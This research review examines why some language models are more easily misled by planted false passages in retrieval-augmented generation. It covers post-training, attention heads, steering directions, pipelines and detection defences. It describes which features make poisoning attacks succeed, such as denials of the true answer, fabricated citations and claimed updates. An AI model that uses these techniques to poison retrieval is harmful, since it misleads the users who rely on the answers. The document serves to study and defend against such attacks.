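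A model's knowledge may protect it more when the prompt tells it to use that knowledge. With that instruction, the models that answered more questions correctly without a document generally resisted the document better, with a rank correlation of 0.9. When the models were given the document without the instruction, the correlation was −0.6. Five models are too few to establish either figure, but the difference suggests that closed-book accuracy could predict vulnerability under one prompt and fail to predict it under another.

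Size may matter mainly because larger models have learned more facts. In Fouilhé and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between a model's size and how often it answers from memory is 0.53 across all six kinds of fact. It is 0.81 for book authors and company founders, almost none of which the small models have learned. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the authors, even when the prompt contained no false statement. The correlation is 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the time. If size had a strong effect apart from how much a model has learned, the correlation should also be strong for facts that nearly all the models have learned.

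Within model families, size also doesn't reliably predict how often a model answers from memory. Averaged over the kinds of fact, the correlation between the two is 0.85 among the Qwen3-Base models, 0.50 in Pythia and 0.20 in GPT-2. On company headquarters, larger Pythia models gave fewer memory answers than smaller ones.

To test popularity more directly, Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often each country's name appears in ordinary text. More common countries produced clearly more memory answers in 17 of the 31 models. In Pythia-12B, the rate of memory answers was 11% for the least common tenth of countries and 75% for the most common tenth, but in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B the rate was flat. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts securely, or that their frequency estimates don't match Qwen3's training data. A simpler explanation is possible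 for the 14B model, which gave memory answers only about 1% of the time with this wording, leaving almost no room for popularity to have an effect.

Qwen3-14B is also the clearest evidence that stored knowledge is not a full explanation. It readily gives the correct capitals after "Of course", so the original question must lead it to disregard information it has stored.

### A default of deferring to documents

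Perhaps many models follow whatever document they are given unless instructed otherwise. This would explain why GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed the document when it came alone and rarely did when told to use their own knowledge. The clearest case is Gemini, which followed the document 96% of the time even after committing to its own answer but only 12% of the time under the instruction, which suggests it can usually ignore a document when told to.

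If this is right, much of the difference between models may come from how they interpret the task, as GPT-5.2's response to sceptical instructions suggested. A question-answering prompt that includes a passage resembles a reading test, where the passage is supposed to be right.

However, an instruction that works against a one-sentence document may be much weaker against a convincing passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used questions with two defensible answers and first found which one each model favoured. They then gave the model a passage, told it to ignore everything it had been given and answer only from its own belief, and offered four choices. GPT-5.2 chose its favoured answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported it, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible case for something else, and 33.7% when the passage made a plausible case for the other defensible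 answer.

The contrast with GPT-5.5's 6.1% is striking, but the two studies used different models and questions as well as documents of different lengths. Reputable sources disagree on the questions in *Task Matters*, so a model might have good reason to reconsider its answer. Even so, a planted passage is more like a plausible argument for the rival answer than a bare assertion.

The instruction had even less effect when Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the rival answer was right. Qwen2.5-7B then chose its own answer 28.1% of the time, down from 48.5%. More forceful instructions helped only a little. Telling Mistral-7B that it "MUST" rely strictly on its own knowledge raised its score against plausible passages from 15% to 23%. Instructions can clearly override a model's default of deferring to context, but how far depends on the model and the passage.

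### Post-training can push either way

Models from different companies differ in size, training text, architecture and post-training. Comparing one model before and after post-training removes most of these differences. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment, post-training lowered the rate of answers from memory by 12.7 percentage points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. It lowered the rate by 5.0 points in Ministral-3 Reasoning, but the experiment limited output to ten tokens, which makes it a poor test of models that normally reason at length before answering.

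Some types of question show much larger effects than the averages. For questions about book authors, post-training raised memory answers by 61.6 points in Ministral-3 Instruct 8B and lowered them by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B. The effect also varies within a family. For questions about official languages, post-training lowered memory answers by 62.2 points in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 3.1 points in the 4B model.

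Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, made the same kind of comparison in three small models, using the same dataset. These are the shares of prompts on which each version followed the context, in per cent:

| Model | Sentence, base | Sentence, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
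| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Post-training made all three models much more resistant to a false sentence but gave them little protection against a passage. The result for Qwen-2.5 is in the opposite direction from Fouilhé and colleagues' average for Qwen3. The two generations may differ, but the prompts also differed. Pandere and colleagues ended theirs with an unfinished copy of the false sentence, while Fouilhé and colleagues ended theirs with a question. Wording alone can move a model by 95 points, so the difference in prompts could account for the whole disagreement.

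Neither team used chat templates, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Leaving them out made the comparison with base models fairer, but people normally use the post-trained models with these markers, which may well affect the result. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction-tuned models are worse at using information in the prompt with the chat template than without it. Few of the training examples they examined depended on supplied text, and the paper's 2024 preprint suggests that models learn from this to give the user's message less weight.

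The effect of post-training can reverse partway through. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning. The tests used false biographies, passages about fictional events and instructions to misquote famous sayings. The rate at which Llama2-7B followed the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard tests kept improving. Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B showed the same rise and fall.

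Goyal and colleagues trace this to two kinds of training example. In some, the context contains a fact the model hasn't learned, such as which instrument a person called Emmy played. In others, the context repeats a fact the model has already learned, such as which instrument Einstein played. Early in training, the model makes large errors on the unfamiliar examples, so they dominate the updates to its weights and train it to use the context. Once it handles them well, the familiar examples dominate, and the model can reduce its remaining errors on those by relying on memory. Two companies could therefore start with the same model and data but end up with different rates of context-following because one trained for longer.

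The choice of training data can also produce a lasting difference. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two versions of each of three base models, one on examples with supporting passages and one on examples without them. On a test where the right response is to follow a passage that contradicts common knowledge, the version trained with passages outscored the other by 75.1% to 54.1% for Llama 2, 72.3% to 60.7% for Llama 3.1, and 71.0% to 58.2% for Qwen2.5. Each pair shares a base model and training procedure, so these gaps of 12 to 21 points must come from whether the training examples included passages.

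Training can increase resistance too. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards Qwen2.5-7B for using its own knowledge when the context is wrong. Accuracy with a wrong context rose from 13.5% to 43.9%, compared with 26.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mixture of right and wrong contexts. Accuracy with a correct context also rose, from 65.7% to 75.1%, so the model had not just learned to ignore context. But half of the training contexts were wrong. When only 1% were wrong, accuracy with a wrong context reached only 17.3%.

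### Linking training to a mechanism

Even if post-training explains why one model is easier to mislead than another, attention heads and steering directions may help explain it too. Post-training can affect an answer only by changing the weights that produce it, so an account of the heads could describe how the training had its effect.

This reply is correct, but it applies equally to any behaviour that training affects. The stronger claim in the research on heads and directions is that a small, measurable part of the network controls the choice between context and memory. Post-training might change that part, or it might make thousands of slight adjustments that no single measurement captures.

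Using the logit lens, Fouilhé and colleagues found that in every model family they tested, the context's answer and the memorized answer separate clearly only in the second half of the network. This is true both of models that usually follow the context and of models that usually follow memory, so it can't explain why they differ. It also doesn't show when a model settles on a source, since the Llama model that Minder and colleagues studied settled on one well before the context's answer became probable.

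Pandere and colleagues' comparison is more informative. They scored each attention head by how much a small change in its output would shift the margin between the two answers. With one-sentence prompts, eight or nine of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same before and after post-training. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the existing heads but changes how strongly they act.

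There is good evidence that the heads are the same, but weaker evidence that their strength changed. The researchers measured how far each head leaned towards the context or memory, and the average barely moved. In Qwen it moved very slightly towards the context, even though the model's behaviour shifted heavily towards memory. The measure is also a ratio, so halving a head's pull towards both answers would not change it.

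Their ablation results come closer to a real test. They replaced the outputs of the five strongest context heads in each version of each model with average values. This shrank the gap between the base and instruct versions from 41 points to about 20 in Llama, from 43 to about 14 in Qwen and from 50 to about 1 in Gemma. Replacing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

The gap would shrink if these heads accounted for the difference, but it would also shrink if an intervention simply pushed both models' rates towards zero, because rates can't go any lower. Converting each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no lower limit, roughly corrects for this. On that scale, the gap still shrinks by about 40% in Llama and 45% in Qwen, while Gemma's remaining rates of 3% to 4% are too low to be informative. The five heads may therefore account for a substantial part of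 the effect of post-training on one-sentence prompts. With passages, the gap in behaviour is at most 12 points to begin with, so the heads have much less to account for.

Lee and colleagues' two versions of Llama 3.1, one trained with passages and one without, also differ internally. When the models wrote answers, the supplied text received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens in the first version and 23.6% in the second. Supplying a passage also changed the first version's internal states much more. These differences are large, and both versions had the same starting point, but they don't show that attention causes the difference in answers. A model that uses a passage more would probably attend to it more in any case.

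Minder and colleagues found something similar for their steering direction. The models that switched best between context and memory on command also had the largest difference in values along that direction between the two instructions. This could help explain why GPT-5.5 responds to an instruction that has little effect on DeepSeek, but it wouldn't explain how they behave when the prompt contains no such instruction.

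To show that an internal quantity carries the effect of training, researchers could copy it from one version of a model into the other. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average margins in favour of the planted answer in versions A and B, and let $m_{A \leftarrow B}$ be A's margin when the quantity is set to the value it has in B. The share of the difference that it carries is

$$\frac{m_A - m_{A \leftarrow B}}{m_A - m_B}.$$

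Suppose A's margin is 3 and B's is 1. If copying B's value into A lowers A's margin to 1.4, the quantity accounts for 1.6 of the 2-point difference, or 80%. Copying in the opposite direction should raise B's margin by a similar amount. Versions of one base model suit this experiment because, as Pandere and colleagues' results suggest, their heads and layers still largely correspond. The Base and Instruct versions of Ministral-3 would be a natural choice, since they differ by more than 20 points on false passages at all three sizes.

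Goyal and colleagues observed context-following rise and then fall during training, which would allow a stricter test of what causes it. Many things inside a model change steadily in one direction as it trains, and any of them could correlate with a behaviour that does the same. Far fewer would rise and then fall along with context-following. Average attention to the context does so in their Llama model, although they don't claim that it causes the change in behaviour. If it does, restoring that attention to its earlier peak in the fully trained model should bring back much of the lost context-following.

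## Do findings from one-sentence prompts hold for several retrieved passages?

In Goyal and colleagues' tests, the context gave one answer and memory gave another, so more attention to the context could favour only the context's answer. A poisoned RAG prompt often contains five or ten passages, some of which give the right answer. More attention to the context could then favour either answer, depending on whether the model attends more to the passage that lists 24 episodes for Chicago Fire's fourth season or to the ones that list 23.

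### What the short prompts leave out

Studies of attention heads score each head by how much it adds to the margin between the planted answer and the stored one. With "The capital of Poland is London", the score distinguishes the two sources because London can come only from the prompt and Warsaw only from memory. In the Chicago Fire prompt, genuine passages may also supply the stored answer, 23. A head that copies 23 from one of them lowers the margin just as a memory head would, so a researcher who looked only at the score would mistake it for a memory head.

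A planted passage also contains an argument for its answer, so applying the findings from short prompts to it assumes that a head does the same job however the claim is presented. Li and colleagues' results count against this assumption, since two heads in Gemma-2b favoured memory when the prompt contained a false sentence and the context when it contained a fluent paragraph. The models' behaviour also changes, as most of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested followed coherent passages at nearly the same rate, regardless of how they had responded to single sentences.

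The short prompts usually present the false claim once, at a fixed distance from the question, so they can't show whether a head's contribution depends on order or repetition. Order hardly matters for one strong attack. When Zhurekbay and colleagues moved their denial passage through all five positions in the prompt, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 93% and 95% for Mistral-7B and between 89% and 93% for Llama 3.1 8B. Repetition had a larger effect in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, where replacing one of four genuine passages with a second planted one raised the ASR of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 41% to 52% on Natural Questions.

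Longer answers weaken the assumption that one token settles the outcome. In an example from the same paper, the right answer is "Natural-language processing" and the attacker wants "Semantic Audio Processing". The margin is still meaningful at the first token where the two answers differ, but a model that opens with a sentence of its own reaches that token late. Chat formatting causes a related problem, because heads are usually measured at the last token of the prompt, which in a chat is a formatting marker instead of a word such as "is". Even small changes of format can matter. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned a repeated sentence into a question, GPT-2 small's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50%.

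Models that reason before answering may not choose between context and memory at the end of the prompt. Such a model may write both 23 and 24 several times and then copy its final answer from its own reasoning. Reasoning does not guarantee protection against planted passages. With one planted passage among five, Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's answer on 84% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 68% for the Llama model. The comparison is uneven because the researchers dropped questions on which Qwen3 had not finished reasoning within 512 tokens.

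### Real evidence and synthetic conflicts

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues tested whether results from synthetic conflicts carry over to text from the web (*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2024). They took 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed and collected up to five snippets of evidence for each, mostly through Google and Bing. Annotators labelled whether each snippet supported the claim, refuted it or left it open. The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs.

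The researchers compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets: CounterFact, which consists of template sentences, and ConflictQA, which contains coherent passages, many of them written by language models. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B judged each claim "True", "False" or "None", once without evidence and once with a single piece of it. The measure of context use, called ACU, starts from how far the evidence moves the probability of each verdict. Let $p_t$ be the probability of verdict $t$ without the evidence and $q_t$ the probability with it. Then

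$$\Delta_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_t - p_t}{1 - p_t} & \text{if } q_t \ge p_t \\[2ex] \dfrac{q_t - p_t}{p_t} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \text{ACU} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_t D_t \Delta_t.$$

$D_t$ is 1 for the verdict the evidence calls for and −1 for the other two. Suppose a snippet refutes a claim, and the probability of False rises from 0.3 to 0.65 while True falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and None from 0.1 to 0.05. False has risen by half the possible increase and the other two have fallen by half, so the ACU is 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

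ACU is better than a raw change in probability for comparing models because it accounts for the starting probability. But equal scores can come from very different changes in the margin. A rise in probability from 0.9 to 0.95 and a rise from 0.01 to 0.505 are both half of the possible increase, although the second is about six times as large in log-odds.

Supporting evidence had a higher ACU on the synthetic datasets than on DRUID, so synthetic conflicts exaggerate how much models use evidence that agrees with a claim. They understate how much models use refuting evidence, whose ACU was often negative on the synthetic datasets, especially ConflictQA, but rarely on DRUID.

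The CounterFact result is odd because every claim in that dataset is false, so the refuting evidence states the true fact and should be easier for models to accept than the supporting evidence, which repeats the falsehood. Hagström and colleagues suggest that the artificial text confuses the models, since it was much less predictable to them than text from the other datasets. Alternatively, evidence that shares nearly all its words with the claim may push a model towards "True" regardless of what the evidence says. Measurements of attention heads on CounterFact could partly reflect the same effect.

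Conflicts with memory were also less common in the real evidence. Llama's verdict from memory alone contradicted 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 58% in DRUID. Half of the snippets in DRUID had no clear stance or were insufficient to settle the claim, and the synthetic datasets leave out such snippets.

Despite these differences, synthetic passages are relevant to poisoning, because an attacker's passage is synthetic too. A language model writes it to be coherent and to address the question directly, so it may resemble ConflictQA's passages more than it resembles a typical web page. The genuine passages retrieved with it are more like DRUID's. If models make more use of generated text that states its answer plainly, the planted passage would have an advantage over the genuine ones. Measuring that advantage would require showing a model both kinds of passage together, but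 in DRUID the models saw one snippet at a time.

Hagström and colleagues also looked for features of a text that predict how much a model uses it. On DRUID, single features such as readability, references to outside sources and word overlap with the claim correlated only weakly with use. Overlap had the strongest correlation for supporting passages in ConflictQA, but this did not hold on DRUID. Llama relied less on long refuting evidence, and both models relied more on refuting evidence from fact-checking sites. The researchers suspect that such pages combine several persuasive features.

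A feature that correlates only weakly with context use in existing web pages may still have a strong effect when an attacker adds it deliberately. Web pages differ in many ways at once, so one feature can mask another's effect. References to outside sources hardly correlated with context use on DRUID, but in Zhurekbay and colleagues' experiment, fabricated citations misled Mistral-7B on 87% of Natural Questions items, compared with 68% for plain assertions.

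Later work, including Fouilhé and colleagues' comparison of false sentences with false passages, supports the main warning about synthetic prompts. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark that followed DRUID, tests techniques for changing how models use context. It tests them on CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID, so it can show when a technique works only on template sentences. Hagström and colleagues cite follow-up tests on more models as further evidence that models differ in how they use context.

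### Which of two answers gets copied?

Zhurekbay and colleagues' component test is a direct challenge to the idea that easily misled models simply copy more. They altered one part of the denial passage at a time and attacked Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash. These are the average success rates over the four models and three question sets, in per cent:

| Version of the planted passage | ASR |
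|---|---|
| Full passage | 75.3 |
| Denial cut to one sentence | 70.7 |
| Denial that does not name the true answer | 66.5 |
| Key terms from the question removed | 65.2 |
| Denial moved to the last sentence | 63.3 |
| False answer asserted, no denial | 58.2 |

Including the denial raised the average by 17.1 points, even though it put the true answer into the planted passage. Compared with a version that kept the denial but left out the true answer, naming 23 made the models about 9 points more likely to answer 24. If a model just copied whatever its prompt contained, another mention of 23 should have made it more likely to answer 23.

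A simplified copying head shows why its strength can't settle the matter. Let the head put a share $a_{24}$ of its attention on 24 and a share $a_{23}$ on 23, and let $g$ be how strongly it promotes what it attends to. Its contribution to the margin is

$$g\,(a_{24} - a_{23}).$$

With $g = 10$ and attention of 0.5 on 24 and 0.2 on 23, the head adds 3 points to the margin. If the two shares are reversed, it subtracts 3 points. Doubling $g$ changes these contributions to 6 and −6, so a stronger copier is easier to mislead in the first case and harder in the second. When 24 is the only answer in the prompt, as in nearly all the one-sentence experiments, $a_{23}$ is zero and a larger $g$ always favours the attacker.

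The copying account could still hold if copying includes selecting what to copy. Earlier layers might mark 23 as the rejected number, after which the copying heads attend to 24. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B selects a source well before the answer becomes probable. Copying would still be the final step, but the difference between models might come from whatever directs the heads' attention.

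Copy suppression is another possible explanation. If memory favours 23, naming 23 in the passage could trigger the attention heads that McDougall and colleagues studied to suppress it. However, the system had answered every question correctly before the attack, so genuine passages often contained the right answer already, and one more mention might add little. A passage that mentioned 23 without rejecting it would test this. If suppression is responsible, that passage should also help the attacker.

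The effect of moving the denial is easier to reconcile with copying. When the denial comes last, 23 appears closer to the end of the passage, and a head that attends more to recent text would copy it more often. Scoring may also account for part of the 17.1 points, because string matching counts responses that mention 24 even when they reject it.

The defender's best argument is that most of the difference between models remains when the passage makes a plain assertion, without the denial. With the full passage, the ASR averaged 90% for Mistral-7B and 52% for DeepSeek, a gap of 37 points. Without the denial, it averaged 70% and 40%, a gap of 30 points. In log-odds, about 60% of the gap remained. Denials make all four models easier to mislead, but copying strength could still contribute to the difference between them, provided the models direct their attention in similar ways.

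### Heads found with whole passages

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for context and memory heads using real search questions and full Wikipedia passages. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their main dataset was NQ-Swap, the reading test with altered passages.

Their method traces the logit of the model's answer back through the network and credits each head with a share of it. For head $h$, let $R_h$ be the size of that share, counting only positive contributions. The researchers computed

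$$\mathcal{D}_h = \text{average } R_h(\text{false answer, with passage}) - \text{average } R_h(\text{true answer, without passage}).$$

They labelled the 100 highest-scoring heads "in-context heads" and the 100 lowest-scoring heads "parametric heads". These roughly correspond to the context heads and memory heads of earlier studies.

Removing 20 of the relevant heads from Llama reduced recall (the share of the expected answer's words that appeared in the response) by 14% to 64%, depending on the test. Removing all 100 reduced it by 44% to 69%, while removing random heads had little effect. The researchers selected the heads using NQ-Swap, but removing them also harmed performance on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions. This is better evidence that the finding generalizes than transfer between two kinds of questions about countries.

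Kahardipraja and colleagues also divided the in-context heads by what they do. One group, the retrieval heads, copies text from the passage. To test them, the researchers inserted the titles of famous poems into biographies and increased the heads' attention to the titles. Recall of the titles was 87% to 97%, compared with 4% to 16% for random heads. The retrieval heads copied the titles even though a poem's title made no sense in the biography, which supports the view that what such heads copy depends on where they attend.

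Other heads, called task heads, encode the question. When the researchers took these heads' outputs from a prompt with a question and inserted them into a biography with no question, the models answered the missing question with recall of 88% to 95%. Removing in-context heads also harmed answers to questions without a passage, probably because it interfered with reading the question. Removing "context heads" could therefore reduce context-following partly by impairing how the model processes the question. Models that interpret the task differently might even differ more in their task heads than in the heads that copy.

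The Atlas experiments used one passage per question, and the altered passages supported only the false answer. They therefore didn't test how the retrieval heads behave when the context contains both a planted passage and a genuine one.

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a broader influence of the prompt, which they call contextual entrainment. Any token in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer, even a random word such as "Promotion". They found this in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. The probabilities typically started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and could rise 10- to 100-fold. False statements produced a larger effect than true ones.

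Niu and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for sets of attention heads that produce the effect. For capital cities, they found a set of 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. Without any context, the correct capital's logit was on average 10.8 higher than the distracting capital's. An unrelated statement about another country's capital reduced this gap to 7.7. Switching off the 36 heads raised the gap to 13.2 and only slightly reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks.

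The set of heads differed by kind of fact, and its size ranged from 30 heads for official languages to 110 for product manufacturers. Niu and colleagues therefore dispute that each head has one fixed role. Their result also makes it risky to score a model by a fixed list of heads, since the list for capitals may not suit a question about television episodes.

Entrainment alone rarely decides an answer. In the test on capitals, the right answer still ranked first on average when the prompt included the distracting statement. A poisoned retrieval also raises the probability of every number in the passages, including both 23 and 24. A shift of about 3 logits could still change the answer when the two are close, particularly if false statements get the larger boost. But Niu and colleagues used contexts of one sentence or one word, so they did not test whether the boosts add up over several passages.

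### Where attention goes among ten passages

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, measured attention in prompts containing ten passages, one of them planted. They added up the attention each passage received from the words of the response, averaged over every head and layer, and converted the totals into shares. In some versions they counted only the five or ten most attended tokens of each passage, so that long passages would not get a larger share just because of their length.

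Genuine passages received roughly equal shares of attention, with slightly more for those near the end. A planted passage received a disproportionately large share wherever it appeared. The researchers calculated the variance of the ten shares and treated anything above 26.2 as suspicious. If nine passages receive equal shares, the tenth needs about a quarter of the total attention to exceed that threshold.

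They also compared a clean set of passages with a poisoned set for the same question and labeled the one with the higher variance as poisoned. Across successful attacks on five models, this was correct 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

High attention to a passage may reflect that it contains the model's answer more than that it is poisoned. Choudhary and colleagues trace the high shares of attention to words that contain or imply the attacker's answer. They measured attention from the finished response, so a response of 24 would naturally attend to a passage containing 24. They also warn that genuine passages can attract unusual attention when very few of them contain the right answer.

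Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, found a similar problem with gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's output is to each word. Their method flags retrieved passages as poisoned when the same influential words recur across them. With five planted passages per question, it identified the attacker's answer for about 90% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset across six small models. But it raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary clean retrievals, and on 39% of those in which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. Agreement between passages produced a similar gradient pattern whether the answer was true or false.

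GPT-4o's internal states are not public, so Choudhary and colleagues measured attention in Mistral-7B and used it to remove suspicious passages before GPT-4o answered. When they counted the five most attended tokens in each passage, the success rate of direct injection on Natural Questions fell from 33% to 2.6%. Because attention measured in Mistral-7B also helped protect GPT-4o, it must largely reflect properties of the passages, and it can't by itself explain why the two models respond to them differently.

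Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that attention causes the answer. They optimised planted passages to spread attention more evenly, and these still succeeded against their filter up to 35% of the time. A planted passage can therefore work without drawing an unusual share of attention.

### Blocking attention between passages

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* describes an intervention on attention itself. Normally, each token can attend to everything before it, including earlier passages. The researchers blocked attention between passages, while the question and the answer could still attend to all of them. They placed a plain assertion directly into the model's prompt, which removes retrieval as a source of variation. These are the success rates on Natural Questions with one planted passage among five, in per cent:

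| Model | Normal attention | Attention between passages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 41 | 17 |
| Qwen-7B | 50 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 26 |
| Llama-70B | 39 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 51 | 36 |

With ten passages, blocking reduced the rate further, to 10% for Llama-8B and 7% for Llama-70B. Blocking had less effect when the attacker planted more passages. When two of five passages were planted, Llama-8B's rate fell only from 52% to 39%.

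The head studies mostly look for components that deliver an answer to the last token. These results show that earlier interactions between passages also matter, and an experiment with one source cannot detect them. The paper proposes that planted passages corrupt the model's representation of genuine ones. As evidence, it reports that the model was less likely to produce the right answer from the internal states of genuine passages when attention was normal than when it was blocked.

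But that explanation can't account for the success rates in the table. In the main experiment the planted passage came last, and tokens in these models can attend only to earlier text, so it could not have affected the genuine passages. The planted passage could attend to the genuine ones, and blocking this may have made it less persuasive. Blocking also creates an input unlike anything in the models' training, and it lowered their accuracy when there was no attack. Further training on the new attention pattern restored that accuracy.

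The attack success rate (ASR) sometimes fell without a similar rise in accuracy. Llama-8B's ASR fell by 24 points, but its accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%, so many responses must have changed from the attacker's answer to another wrong answer or to no answer.

Attention between passages does little to explain why Mistral-7B is easier to mislead than Llama-8B. Blocking it has a large effect within each model, but the gap between the two models only falls from 0.56 to 0.54 in log-odds.

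The evidence on multiple passages and the evidence on individual heads come from separate experiments:

| Study | Passages in the prompt | What the researchers changed or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kahardipraja and colleagues | One | Individual heads |
| Niu and colleagues | One sentence or one word | Sets of heads |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Ten | Attention averaged over all heads |
| *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* | Five or ten | Attention between passages, in all heads |

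An experiment could connect these findings to poisoned retrieval by putting a planted passage among genuine ones, recording which passage each retrieval head attends to, and then redirecting those heads from one answer to the other. If redirecting them changed the answer in both an easily misled model and a resistant one, researchers could compare which passages the heads in each model attend to without intervention.

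### One model in four pipelines

Adding more genuine passages doesn't always help. Zhurekbay and colleagues varied the total from one passage to twenty, always including their denial passage. The attack success rate rose from 87% to 93% for Mistral-7B and stayed between 83% and 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. How the system uses the passages can matter much more than how many it retrieves.

*Architecture Matters* ran GPT-5-mini in four pipelines on 921 questions from Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question. The standard pipeline puts ten passages into one prompt. An agentic pipeline lets the model run searches and choose when to stop. In a debate pipeline, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debate the answer. A recursive pipeline gives the model about 2,600 passages, which it searches and compares by writing code.

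The paper tested a passage written in ordinary prose and a false update. The figures below cover only questions that the pipeline answered correctly without an attack and for which the planted passage reached the model, in per cent:

| Pipeline | Ordinary false passage | False update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.3 | 81.9 |
| Debate | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Agentic | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| Recursive | 16.1 | 24.4 |

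Results for the false update vary by nearly 58 points across pipelines, even though every pipeline uses the same weights and therefore the same attention heads. Results for the same type of attack ranged from 44% to 83% across Zhurekbay and colleagues' eight models on Natural Questions, a spread of 39 points. The two studies used different questions and scoring, but the pipeline can matter as much as the choice of model.

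The recursive pipeline may have resisted the planted passage because it compares passages by code, but that passage was also mixed in with far more passages. The experiment can't separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to give the agentic pipeline the same 2,600 passages.

In the debate pipeline, the false update had almost no advantage over the ordinary passage. A claim that other sources are outdated may be less persuasive when the copy of the model reading it cannot see those sources at first. The debate pipeline is a weak test of this idea, though, because it answered only 57% of questions correctly even without an attack, compared with about 92% for the other pipelines.

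These results mean that comparisons between models depend on the pipeline used. An internal score taken from one prompt with ten passages might predict GPT-5-mini's behavior well in the standard pipeline but poorly in the agentic one, where the model's own searches determine which passages its attention heads process. *Architecture Matters* tested only one model, so it doesn't show whether changing the pipeline lowers the attack's success rate by a similar amount for every model or changes which models are easiest to mislead.

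## Has any internal measurement predicted which models are most easily misled?

A short search found no study that measured an internal quantity in several models, attacked the same models, and checked whether the quantity predicted which ones adopted the attacker's answer most often, though one may exist. Such a test would have to use the same passages for every model, and the same pipeline, because GPT-5-mini's results varied greatly between pipelines.

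*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this, because it compares behaviour across models and also examines the internals of one. Each of its 3,500 problems states a false rule, gives worked examples that obey it, and asks a question to which the false rule and the real one give different answers. The wording hints that the false rule has no authority, for instance by presenting it as someone's personal theory. Across six frontier models, the share of answers that followed the real rule, among those that matched either rule, ranged from 13.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

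The researchers studied internal activity in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B Base. They searched its last twelve layers for neurons (the individual units of the feed-forward blocks) that became more active when the prompt included the worked examples and that pushed towards the false answer. Resetting the 50 strongest candidates to their values without the examples moved the margin towards the true answer by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.07. Resetting comparable random neurons did almost nothing. The researchers didn't measure these neurons in any of the six frontier models, so the result can't explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash did so badly.

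Shih and colleagues measured one internal effect in three model families but didn't compare its size with how easily each model is misled.

### What the correlation of 0.908 covers

Minder and colleagues report the most promising figure. They found a direction that selects between context and memory, then measured a model's average value along it when the model was told to use the context and when it was told to ignore it. The distance between the two averages had a correlation of 0.908 with pair accuracy, the share of questions on which the model follows both instructions.

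All the points in that correlation are configurations of Llama-3.1-8B. They include the base and instruction-tuned versions, some fine-tuned on the task, some given ten worked examples and some given neither. Configurations that differ only in the worked examples are the same model with different prompts. The paper reports that the correlation is statistically significant but shows the number of configurations only in a chart. There would be six if both versions were prepared in all three ways. With six unrelated models, a correlation would need to reach 0.81 to pass the usual 5% test, but these configurations are related.

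Separate calculations for Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B gave correlations above 0.87. The relationship therefore appears within each of three model families, but Minder and colleagues did not calculate it across them. The raw distances could not be compared across families because the directions have different scales.

Pair accuracy also doesn't measure how vulnerable a model is to poisoning. A model that adopts every false passage, whatever the instruction, has an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, and one that never adopts any has an ASR of 0%. Yet both have a pair accuracy of zero, because each always disobeys one of the two instructions. Even a measurement that predicted pair accuracy perfectly would not show which of these models is easier to mislead.

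Some correlation was also to be expected, because a model can't give different answers under the two instructions unless its internal states differ somewhere. The result is informative because the difference appears along a single direction, even in configurations that Minder and colleagues did not use to find that direction.

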